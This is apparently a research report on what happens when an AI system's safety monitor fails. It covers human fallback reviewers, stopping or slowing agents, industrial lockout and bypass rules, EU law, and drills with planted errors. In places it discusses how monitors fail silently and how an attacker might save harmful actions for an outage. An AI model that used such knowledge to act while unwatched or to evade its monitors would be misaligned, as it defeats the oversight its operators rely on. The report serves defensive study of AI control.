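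Sending human reviewers more requests can reduce safety. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), each request tires the reviewer a little and makes them more likely to approve requests automatically, so referring every request to a person lets through more harm than referring them more selectively. The reviewers were simulated, but the result fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. An outage could easily overload reviewers in this way.

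People clearing faults at machines often misjudged what would happen next. The operator who freed the engine block had no list of the movements waiting to start. Reviewers of an AI system have an advantage because the software can record every command, but a complete record only helps a reviewer who knows what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent missed hidden defects but were confident. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A person taking over from a monitor also starts without knowing what the agent has been doing, and Gaube and colleagues regard that knowledge as a condition for a safe handover.

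Stopping is often easier with software. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code manual, describes three responses to an unavailable monitor, depending on what has failed. If the server that reviews an action returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If Anthropic has temporarily switched the monitor off, new sessions start with manual approval, which is a full human fallback. If the monitor can't review the work of a helper agent, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

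Other systems can't stop so simply. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot carrying a mug may need to find a surface to put it on before it stops. The system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* halts its robots if the safety software crashes, but the paper acknowledges that halting could itself cause failures in time-critical work. Software doesn't automatically stop when a check is missing. Gan and Gan note that code can still compile when the tool that scans it for flaws has failed to analyse it.

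Many AI actions are also easier to undo than a crushed finger. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 998,481 actions by customers' AI agents and judged only 0.8% of them (such as sending an email to a customer) irreversible. At that rate, the example would still include 800 irreversible actions a day, and harmful actions are probably irreversible more often than harmless ones. If four of the 9.9 missed actions were irreversible, undoing the rest would still leave eight times as much harm as a normal day, even if all of that day's 0.5 misses were irreversible. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because the model saw each action in isolation and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

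Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how soon someone reviews it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, counts human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time left to reverse the action. If review takes a week, for example, the reviewer can still restore a deleted file that the system keeps for 30 days, but can't cancel a payment that had to be cancelled within an hour.

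The analogy is closest when one cause both disables the check and creates the danger it should catch. At a machine, a jam stops production and brings a person into the danger zone. With AI, a software update might break the monitor and also make the agent behave worse. If harmful actions doubled to 20 on the bad day, nearly 20 would get through, which is 40 times the normal number. One such day in 100 would then account for 29% of all misses. *Physical AI* warns that a shared fault in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the check on a robot's actions and the assumptions behind its fallback. A monitor built on a language model may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes making their failures independent as a key challenge.

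All these estimates use average rates of harm, and a system able to react to the outage would make them too low.

### Evaluators can usually wait

An evaluator's failure does not immediately put anyone at risk, because no actions pass through it. If the tests for a new model break down on Monday, the developer can usually postpone the release until they are fixed. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which can stop a single output, and systemic oversight, which often uses data collected over days or weeks to prevent future harm.

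The risk rises if the developer goes ahead without the evaluator. Suppose one candidate model in ten has a serious fault, the evaluator catches 95% of such faults, and people working without it catch 75%. The chance of releasing a faulty model then rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. This rise is smaller than the one on the day the monitor is down, but the consequences of that one decision last until someone withdraws the model. Waiting for the evaluator to return would keep the chance at 0.5%.

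Waiting is also risky when the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the current one. When OpenAI wanted to withdraw its sycophantic update, a long delay for testing would have kept users exposed to it. And if the evaluator fails silently, no one knows there is a reason to wait, because it appears to be working and its score seems to support proceeding.

Some evaluators also run continuously, grading a model's answers while it trains. A fault in one of these evaluators can affect thousands of training steps before anyone notices, much as a fault in a monitor affects thousands of actions. Pausing training wastes expensive computing time but leaves the public no worse off, so the evaluator's exposure window is still easier to close than the monitor's.

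### Two readings of the machine evidence

One can argue that the evidence from machine accidents carries over to AI oversight, and even understates the problem, because physical danger is only part of the risk. The injured operators acted on a system after misjudging its next step, while a protection that would have covered the mistake was missing. Reviewers who take over from a failed monitor are in the same position. The dispatchers in Shanghai and the engineer at Amazon made comparable mistakes from a distance. A jammed machine tends to stop, whereas an AI system may continue at full speed after its monitor fails, and its mistakes can affect far more people than a robot arm can.

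The opposing view is that the machine figures mostly reflect the danger of standing next to a machine. In the invented robot cell, troubleshooting looked 60 times as dangerous as other operation, but less than twice as dangerous as other work within reach. Nobody has to come within reach of an AI system to repair it. Much AI work can also pause for a few hours without much loss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so many of these systems already stop regularly. If the example system stops an hour after its monitor fails, 0.4 harmful actions get through that day. The postponed work adds about 0.5 when it runs later under the repaired monitor, so the outage lets through less than half an extra harmful action overall.

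The opposing view is right that no percentage or ratio from factories can predict how much harm an AI system will do during an outage. But the risk still rises, and showing this doesn't require the analogy. If a monitor was stopping most harmful actions and nothing equally good replaces it, more of them will get through. Pausing the AI system is a good response where possible, but it can't prevent harm in the hours or months before anyone notices that the monitor has failed.

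The evidence from machines is more relevant to the narrower claim that people who step in also create new harm, for example by repairing the wrong thing or restarting too soon. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests before the Hugging Face break-in fits that claim, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the number of harmful actions that get through per 100,000 actions, counted separately for normal running and for each phase of an outage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends a measure of this kind, *hazard per opportunity*. Dividing by actions rather than hours would keep a system from looking safer just because it slows down during an outage. Developers would also need to record how long each failure went unnoticed, how much work went unchecked, and how much of the harm people later undid.

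To test whether intervention itself adds danger, researchers should count both the harmful actions the system attempts and those that get through. If 10 in every 100,000 of its actions are harmful attempts before, during and after the monitor's outage, the extra harm comes only from the missing check. If attempts rise during a repair or just after a restart, the intervention may be making the system more dangerous, just as freeing a jammed part can make a machine more dangerous.

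Data from real outages alone can't show whether human fallback raises risk, because, as Gan and Gan point out, the same system change may cause both the outage and the poor performance that follows. A developer could avoid this problem by running drills on randomly chosen days. The monitor would still block dangerous actions, but reviewers would judge the same actions without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show what the reviewers missed, without adding risk. With 100 deliberately planted errors, the developer could measure a catch rate of around 75% to within about nine percentage points either way. The planted errors should resemble the cases reviewers would face in a real outage, because a monitor that fails on unfamiliar cases leaves those cases to people.

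Drills would not measure the danger of a real repair or restart, and one company may have too few real ones to study. In the example, it would take about 20 outage days to reliably detect a one-fifth rise in attempted harmful actions. With one outage day in every 100, collecting that much data would take more than five years. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls for shared databases of AI failures, modelled on the system through which aviation staff in the United States report safety problems. To measure the risk of human fallback, such a database would also have to include outages in which nothing went wrong, with the number of actions taken in each.

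## Should an AI system stop or slow down when its monitor fails?

Once people know that an AI monitor has failed, they can leave the system running, stop it, or slow it enough to check everything it does. In the example of the system taking 100,000 actions a day, slowing is nearly as safe as stopping. Factories, refineries and nuclear plants have long restricted machines while a protection is missing. Their rules are useful models, but there is little proof that they reduce accidents.

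### Slowing to the reviewers' pace

In that example, 2.5 harmful actions get through in the six hours before anyone notices the failure. The system then continues at full speed for the remaining 18 hours while people check 2% of its actions, and another 7.4 harmful actions get through. If the operator instead allowed only the 1,500 actions that people can check in that time, those would include 0.15 harmful actions on average, and reviewers who catch 75% of harmful actions would miss about 0.04. The day's total would fall from about 9.9 to about 2.5, nearly all from the first six hours.

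The harm falls almost entirely because the system does 98% less, and the reviewers contribute very little. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the total would be 2.6, and it would hardly rise further if they checked nothing.

The number of missed harmful actions depends on which 1,500 actions the operator allows. If the operator allowed the most urgent work, and it contained half of the harmful actions, the reviewers would see 3.75 harmful actions and miss 0.9 of them at a catch rate of 75%, or 3.2 at 13.6%. People choosing what a slowed system may do should pick the safest actions, although people auditing a system at full speed should look at the riskiest.

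The table shows how many harmful actions get through on the day of the failure, depending on when someone notices:

| Time until someone notices | Full speed, people check 2% | Slowed to what people can check | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 hours | 9.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 hours | 9.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the monitor's failure goes unnoticed for six hours, the postponed work adds about 0.4 when it later runs under the repaired monitor, whether the operator slowed or stopped the system.

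Somebody has to notice that the monitor has failed before they can stop or slow the system, unless the system restricts itself. A system that *fails closed* blocks activity when its monitor is unavailable, while one that *fails open* lets the activity continue. If every action needs the monitor's approval before it can run, the system stops when the monitor crashes, even if nobody has noticed the crash.

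*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype robot with two arms that hold up patients who can't keep the position needed for a breast X-ray. The arms can move only after the system has confirmed the patient's posture, its own readiness and the radiographer's approval, so a missing confirmation keeps them still.

But failing closed doesn't help when the monitor still responds but gives wrong answers. The simplest such failure is a monitor that starts approving everything. An operator could catch this by sending the monitor a known dangerous action every ten minutes, in a form that can't run, and stopping the system if the monitor approves it. The failure would then go unnoticed for ten minutes at most, and on average fewer than 0.1 harmful actions would get through in that time. A monitor that had stopped detecting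 just one kind of harm could still pass the test.

### Lockout and the worker's own key

The strictest industrial rule is *lockout*, in which workers lock off a machine's energy before repairing it. OSHA's standard also requires them to know what kinds of energy the machine uses before they turn it off, to shut it down in an orderly way, and to verify that its energy is cut off before they touch it.

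Each lock identifies the person who attached it, and normally only that person may remove it. When a crew repairs a machine together, every member adds a personal lock, so the machine can't start until everyone has finished, even if some of them don't know where the others are. A personal lock would have protected the worker who died inside the industrial mixer, because the supervisor could not have switched it on without the worker's key.

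A warning tag can sometimes replace the lock, but OSHA requires employers to teach workers that a tag doesn't physically restrain anything and "may evoke a false sense of security". Telling an AI agent to wait is like using a tag, because it works only if the agent obeys. Revoking the agent's credentials or cutting its network connection is closer to a lock. Jobs the agent scheduled or programs it started may still keep running, just as a compressed spring can move a machine after its power is cut. The operator would need to cancel those too, then try a harmless action to check that the agent can no longer act.

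Deciding who should hold the key is harder when lockout is applied to an AI system. The person repairing the monitor is in no danger from the system, and the customers it might harm usually don't know that the monitor is down. One solution would be to give a lock to the person responsible for each thing the system can damage. The owner of a customer database, for instance, could suspend the system's write access and restore it only when satisfied that the monitor works. Lockout works well for AI systems where such an owner exists and can cut off access. Otherwise, the key would probably go to the team that most wants the system running again.

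OSHA's *Relationship of 1910.147, The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard* states that the standard's exception for minor servicing applies only if the danger zones are properly guarded. By analogy, an AI system could continue routine, reversible actions in a restricted workspace without its monitor. Being routine would not be enough, because clearing a jam is also routine and can still be dangerous.

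### Whether the lockout rule saved lives

OSHA expected the standard to prevent 85% of deaths from uncontrolled hazardous energy. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (2007), using American death records from 1980 to 2001. They counted 3,323 machinery deaths in manufacturing and compared the death rates before and after the standard took effect in January 1990.

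Bulzacchelli and colleagues found no significant effect of the standard on the death rate in any version of their analysis. The rate had hardly changed during the 1980s and fell by 4.59% a year from 1990, but machinery deaths in construction, which the standard doesn't cover, fell almost as fast, by 4.53% a year. After adjusting for changes in the economy and the workforce, the researchers estimated that the standard had raised the death rate by 0.05 per 100,000 full-time workers, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.25.

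The central estimate is about seven extra deaths a year, with an interval from roughly 20 fewer to 35 more. OSHA's prediction implied 64 to 113 fewer, far outside that range. However, the study counted all machinery deaths because the records don't show which ones lockout could have prevented. Those made up between 43% and 76% of the total, so a modest benefit could be hidden among the rest. By the paper's estimate, the study also had only a 50% to 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as OSHA predicted.

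OSHA's own review was more favourable, concluding that the standard was necessary and should stay as it was, according to Relias Media's *Lockout/tagout standard successful in saving lives*. In two of the review's analyses, deaths appeared to have fallen among unionised car and steel workers. But Bulzacchelli and colleagues point out that the car industry figures began only after the standard took effect, and that the steel figures were shares of all deaths, which can fall just because other deaths rise.

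The standard may have had little effect because many employers ignored it and some of the others had already been using lockout for years. Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2008) reviewed 592 investigations of deaths involving hazardous energy and found that nobody had attempted lockout in at least 58.8% of the incidents. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in the same investigations, workers had definitely attempted lockout in only 6% of cases, and the investigators couldn't tell in 26%.

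A machine with no energy is very likely safer to work on, but these reports can't be used to measure how much safer, because they don't show how often people use lockout when nobody dies. If people locked out machines in half of all repairs, and those repairs accounted for only 6% of the deaths, lockout would cut the risk by more than 90%. If they locked out machines in only 6% of repairs, the same share of deaths would show no benefit.

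Parker and colleagues also tried to improve compliance in 160 small American metalworking businesses. Safety consultants from insurance companies inspected 12 machines at each, helped the owner make a plan, and inspected again after a year. At the start, 88% of the checks for lockable switches were positive, but the average score for posted lockout procedures was 8%. The businesses had nearly all the hardware and almost none of the instructions for using it. The score for procedures rose to 33% by the end. The study had no comparison group and measured procedures rather than injuries, so it doesn't show that anyone was safer.

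An AI developer could also easily have a working stop button and no agreed rule about when to press it. The 2007 study suggests that even a written rule may achieve little if people don't follow it. An AI developer has an advantage, though, because it can build the rule into the system, whereas OSHA had to persuade many employers.

### Reduced speed with a hand on the switch

When a robot must be repaired with the power on, manual mode limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second and uses the three-position switch. According to OSHA's robot manual, this speed is slow enough for a person to avoid the robot. If a worker takes one second to react, the arm travels at most 25 centimetres in that time, compared with two metres for an arm moving at two metres per second.

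The robot runs only while someone holds the switch, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard in a panic, so nobody has to find a stop button. The case for manual mode rests mainly on this reasoning about reaction times, which is hard to test against injury records because they rarely give the robot's speed.

An AI system could have a similar control if a reviewer's permission covered only the next few actions and then expired. The system's speed would be limited by how many actions each reviewer could check in an hour, which would be 60 if each check took a minute.

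The comparison with robots is limited because a slow robot also hits people less hard, while a command to delete a database does the same damage whether it runs at once or after a minute's delay. Slowing an AI system helps only by reducing the number of actions or by giving somebody time to find the bad ones. Reduced speed therefore works as a safeguard for AI systems when reviewers can understand each action in the time they have and make a real decision about it. Someone who approves every request without reading it defeats the safeguard, as an operator does by taping a robot's enabling switch in its middle position.

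### Time limits on running without protection

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic safety systems that, for example, close a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers sometimes bypass one of these systems to test or repair it while the plant keeps running. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, permits this under conditions quoted in Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override*. A hazard analysis must first show that *compensating measures*, planned temporary ways of managing the risk, are adequate. Someone must authorise and log each bypass, and the operators must know how long it may last. The bypass must also leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working.

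Engineers calculate how reliable a safety system is by assuming a maximum repair time, usually 72 hours. A bypass that exceeds this limit makes their calculation wrong. Ed Marszal, chief executive of the safety consultancy Kenexis, has worked on a related American standards committee since 1994. He says in a Kenexis podcast that the 72-hour figure comes from the working week: if a device fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon, the day shift can fix it on Monday.

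If no other device does the job of the one under repair, a person has to do it. According to Kenexis, this person needs to know which measurement to watch, the value at which to act and what to do. The plant must also check that the person could realistically do this in time. By that standard, the reviewers in the AI example are not an adequate compensating measure, because they never see 98% of the actions.

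There is little direct evidence that these limits prevent accidents. AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) says improper bypasses have caused many incidents, but it doesn't say how many bypasses ended safely or whether plants with strict limits had fewer accidents. Kenexis sells software for tracking bypasses, which gives it a reason to recommend more elaborate procedures.

The requirement for a time limit also suits AI, but 72 hours is too long. Suppose a refinery needs a safety system once in ten years. The chance of needing it during a 72-hour bypass is then about one in 1,200. In the AI example, there are ten harmful actions a day, so 30 would go undetected during a 72-hour outage, compared with 1.5 if the monitor were working.

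*Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) defines a maximum out-of-service time for a safeguard that has no available alternative. An operator can set a similar limit for an AI monitor by deciding how much extra harm to accept. Suppose an AI system attempts 10 harmful actions a day and its monitor catches 95% of them, so that it normally misses 50 in 100 days. If the operator will tolerate 10% more misses over that period, the allowance is five. Running without the monitor adds 9.5 misses a day, which uses up the allowance in about 12.6 hours.

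A better monitor gets a shorter limit. At a catch rate of 99%, the same 10% allowance lasts 2.4 hours, and at 75% it lasts 80 hours. The unnoticed part of the outage also counts toward the limit, so if nobody notices for six hours, nearly half of the 12.6 hours have passed before the repair begins. A limit that starts only when someone opens a repair ticket would therefore allow much more harm than the operator intended.

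Nuclear plants set the limits in advance. In the United States, a reactor's licence includes *technical specifications*, which list the equipment that must be working and what the crew must do if it isn't. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, a plant that loses one of its two emergency cooling trains generally has 72 hours to restore it. If it misses that deadline, the crew must take the reactor out of power operation within another six hours. If neither train can provide the required cooling, the crew must start preparing to shut down within one hour. Some plants may calculate longer repair times, up to 30 days, if the risk stays low enough.

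The main benefit of setting a reactor's repair deadlines in advance, with a shutdown required if they are missed, is that nobody has to argue for a shutdown during a fault, when stopping is expensive and the repair often seems nearly finished. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether the deadlines prevent them, so the case for the deadlines depends on risk calculations.

The most useful feature for AI is that the deadline depends on how much protection remains. An operator with a second, independent monitor still working might reasonably keep the system running for a day, while one with no monitor left should begin stopping it at once. This approach works for AI only if the remaining monitor can do the whole job. Two monitors built on the same language model might not count as independent, because they could fail together.

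### The case against stopping

The most obvious objection to stopping is that it delays work. If one day in 100 has an outage like the one in the example, stopping for 18 hours delays 0.75% of the work and prevents about 7 (12%) of the 59 misses that would otherwise happen over those 100 days. Many operators would accept that trade, but the case for stopping isn't overwhelming, since a slightly better monitor would prevent more misses without delaying anything.

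The argument for stopping is stronger if someone might wait for an outage to do harm. An average is of little use in that case, because an attacker who knew the monitor was down could save the worst actions for that day. Gan and Gan make a related point about minimum standards for human reviewers. A standard that applies every day doesn't depend on how rare outages are, so an attacker can't defeat it by concentrating errors in them. The same is true of a rule that always stops the system when its monitor is down, at least once someone knows about the failure. But such a rule also lets anyone who can crash the monitor shut down the whole service.

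Stopping can also hurt people. A patient may be leaning on the arms of the mammography robot when a confirmation fails, and letting go would presumably be worse than holding still. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore include a stop in which the arms don't move but the system keeps sensing, so that staff can recover safely. A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a crew that shuts down because of a cooling fault still depends on whatever cooling is left. Before adopting a stop rule, a developer should check whether a safe stop depends on the part whose failure would trigger it.

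The lockout standard has an exemption for a similar situation. Workers may weld a new connection onto a pressurised pipeline without shutting it down if the employer can demonstrate that continuous service is essential and that a shutdown is impractical. According to OSHA, they must also follow documented procedures and use special equipment that gives "proven effective protection". An AI system that helps to run a hospital or a power grid might qualify for an exemption on similar terms, but a system would not qualify if a developer would only lose a day's work by stopping it.

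The most worrying objection is that people will bypass the rule. The Swedish operators whose pallets kept jamming lost about a minute at each restart, and that delay was enough for someone to disable the interlock. If an AI monitor fails twice a week and halts everyone's work each time, users will look for a way to run the system without the monitor. A strict rule could then leave the system less protected than a lenient one, because people who disconnect the monitor during an outage may not reconnect it afterwards.

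IEC 61511 provides an official way to bypass a safety system. AIChE recommends that workers note every bypass in the unit's logbook and discuss it at shift handover. It also suggests checking whether automatic bypass timers allow enough time to start the process but too little for an incident to develop. An AI developer could offer a similar override that requires a second person's approval and expires automatically. People could still misuse it, but the misuse would at least be visible.

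### Keeping part of the system running

An operator can avoid many of the drawbacks of stopping by restricting only the most dangerous actions. When Anthropic classified its customers' agent actions, it judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, the example system would attempt about 600 irreversible actions in the 18 hours after someone notices the failure. Reviewers with time for 1,500 checks could examine them all while the other 99.2% of actions continued.

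Suppose that 40% of the harmful actions are irreversible, so that three of the 7.5 in those 18 hours are among the 600. Reviewers who caught 75% of these would let 0.75 through, while holding all 600 until the monitor was working would let none through. The other 4.5 harmful actions would run, but people could in principle undo them. That is a good result for delaying less than 1% of the work, if the system can identify the irreversible actions. A real list of those actions would contain mistakes, and somebody would still have to find the reversible damage in time to repair it.

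Another option is to have a cheaper second monitor take over after six hours. If it catches half of the harmful actions, it lets through about 3.8 of the 7.5 that follow, for a day's total of 6.3. That is more than if the system were slowed, but no work stops. Running the second monitor all the time helps more, because it also halves the harmful actions before anyone notices the failure, from 2.5 to 1.25. Restrictions that begin only after someone notices can't reduce that number. These figures assume that the two monitors fail independently and miss different things.

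Reviewers can also become more suspicious, accepting more false alarms to catch more errors. Gan and Gan treat stopping as the extreme case, in which people hold back everything. In their model, if the organization with the middle checker rejects 20% of good work instead of 5%, the share of errors it catches at the start of an outage rises from 50% to 78.9%. Even then, its reviewers would need about four times their current skill to catch 99%, so more suspicion is not a substitute for stopping when errors are very dangerous.

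The operator could also replace the AI system during the outage. As Gan and Gan mention, some AI control schemes use the output of a weaker but trusted model whenever the main model's work looks suspicious. The trusted model could take over all the work that can't wait. It would do the work less well, but the operator already trusts it without a monitor, so would lose little protection when the monitor fails.

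A sensible default might combine these measures by letting reversible work continue under a second monitor, holding irreversible actions for review, and stopping completely if the second monitor also fails or a deadline passes. The order matters because each step gives people less reason to bypass the rule than an immediate halt would.

### What the law and developers' rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Articles 14 and 15 are relevant to a monitor outage. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar that brings them to a safe halt. Article 15 requires the systems to be resilient to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through backup and fail-safe plans.

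Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organization has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend the system's use.

None of the three articles mentions a failed monitor. An organization that lost a check that had been stopping most harmful actions would arguably have reason to suspend the system under Article 26, but it would have to make that judgment itself. The act requires a way to stop the system and, in some circumstances, a decision to stop it, but unlike a nuclear licence, it sets no fixed deadlines. Gan and Gan identify a similar gap in the rules on human oversight, which don't specify how to verify that overseers can cope while an automated component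 is unavailable.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, they won't cover every system with a monitor. A general programming assistant, for example, would probably not count as high-risk.

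At least one developer, Anthropic, has published a rule for this. Claude Code blocks an action when its monitor returns no verdict, but starts new sessions with manual approval when Anthropic has switched the monitor off. Manual approval slows the tool, since it has to wait for an answer each time, though not by much if the user approves quickly. OpenAI's public account of its long-running model contains no such rule, though companies may well have rules they don't publish.

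*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system should gain autonomy only where each safety property has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to take charge of problems. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this idea. For a monitor outage, the signal might be a missing verdict or the approval of a test action that the monitor should have blocked. The response might be to hold irreversible actions, and the named person might be an on-call engineer with the authority to stop everything. If that engineer must first get permission from the manager whose deadline is at risk, the system will probably keep running.

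## How should reviewers prepare, and what must be checked before restart?

While an AI system is stopped so that engineers can repair its monitor, people may still have to check urgent work, and someone must decide when the system can restart. Nuclear plants, airlines and chemical plants have detailed rules for preparing people and returning equipment to service, but most of the equivalent rules for AI are still proposals.

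### Keeping reviewers in practice

*Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That is about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who does less must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a tour of the whole plant and all the required shift handovers.

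*Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Those made in a good enough simulator count. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more supervised by a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

In the test of pilots' manual skill, recent flying predicted skill better than total experience did. That supports rules of this kind, but it doesn't show that three landings or seven shifts are enough. The rules also count activity rather than skill, so an operator could meet them by working seven shifts without seeing a fault. Gan and Gan point out that reactor operators therefore also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year.

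For people who back up an automated checker, Gan and Gan propose the same combination of a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the standard. They would set the minimum by the share of errors reviewers need to catch, not by hours. Exercises could replace some routine work. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. A developer would still have to check that its exercises cover the range of real cases.

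Hours spent with AI agents would be a poor measure of how well prepared a reviewer is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent often missed defects that the standard checks did not reveal. Beginners in the programming language dealt with 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced ones with 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the percentages are rough, but they suggest that reviewers should practise the underlying work as well as approving it. With that change, the practice rules transfer well to AI.

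### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was one of the added images. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted threats were also better at catching real prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. Planted errors can therefore measure a skill that matters outside the test.

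One screener may happen to get easier images than another, so a fair comparison takes many of them. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each screener had to see for a given *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance:

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
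| 0.7, enough to compare groups | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8, the minimum for decisions about one person | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9, better for such decisions | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The numbers rose because screeners' scores rose. Once most screeners find around 90% of the planted threats, their scores are too similar to rank. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

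In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for AI developers. The test would involve planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Their organization, Apollo Research, has already planted failures to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might benefit if developers adopted the idea.

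According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody had published such a test of the staff who review the monitors' flags. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers planted dangerous commands, but it measured how people approve an agent's requests, which is a different job from reviewing flags.

For an outage drill, a developer could plant errors in records that experts have verified as harmless. Reviewers would check one set of records without seeing the monitor's verdicts, then a second set with the verdicts visible. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a comparable experiment in which researchers look for errors in an AI-written paper, some with an AI audit tool and some without. It also describes a separate test of AI auditors, in which 25 of 50 claims are corrupted using a fixed list of eight kinds of error. A fixed list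 makes results easy to compare, but people who take the test repeatedly may learn the list.

The test also needs plenty of error-free cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan's measure of skill, *d′*, corrects for a tendency to reject. Suppose a team catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of error-free cases. A test with 100 faulty and 100 error-free cases would estimate its *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. If the false-alarm rate is held at 5%, that is compatible with catching anywhere from about 31% to 69% of errors. With 400 error-free cases, the standard error falls to 0.16 and the range narrows to 38–62%. The extra cases help because the team would wrongly reject only about five out of 100, and chance could easily make that two or eight.

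Reviewing 500 cases at a minute each would take one person more than eight hours. Code takes longer to review: Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the hidden defects and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved them, so 500 such tasks would take one person between 48 and 90 hours. A developer could divide the cases among its reviewers, but this would show how good the team is and very little about each member.

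Where people review very little, planting errors in their ordinary work, as airports do, would be too slow, and separate drills would be quicker. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged records a week. If 3% of those were planted, it would take more than a year to collect 100 planted records.

Reviewers' opinions can't replace the tests. Dissanayake's participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

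### Drills that differ from a real outage

Planted errors can be easier to recognise than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners judged that 34% of a sample of planted images looked wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Scores on planted images still predicted performance with real items at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, so a drill can be useful without being perfect. But developers should expect people to catch more errors in a drill than in an outage, particularly if they suspect that it is a drill.

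Reviewers may also face unfamiliar work during a real outage, for example because agents have started using a new tool, so someone has to keep writing new test cases.

A short drill could also be misleading because people are alert at the start. Dissanayake's participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) in tasks right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the effect is real, announcing an outage may sharpen reviewers' attention only until they have seen a few harmless actions, so a drill should last for hours and include errors near the end.

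Feedback may help reviewers find hidden defects. The same participants dealt with 28% of them in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how well their first solutions had worked. Practice could also explain the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Of the industrial safeguards for reviewers, planted errors are probably the easiest to transfer to AI, because the software already keeps the records and can present an altered copy without running it.

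### Procedures and permits during the repair

During the outage, people need to know what they may do and who decides. CSB's *Management of Change* (2001) describes two American accidents in the autumn of 1998 that happened while staff were improvising.

At the Equilon refinery in Washington State, a storm cut the power and left hot, tarry oil in the bottom of a large drum. The staff had no written procedure for emptying a partly filled drum. Part of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outside read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full one. The supervisor and operators met and decided to open it. The core was still extremely hot. Vapour burst into flames, and six people died, including the supervisor. A heat calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer was at the meeting.

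They had taken precautions. The supervisor and an operator limited the number of people near the drum, and the workers who unbolted it wore breathing apparatus against toxic vapour. A complete form listing those precautions would still have missed the danger that killed them.

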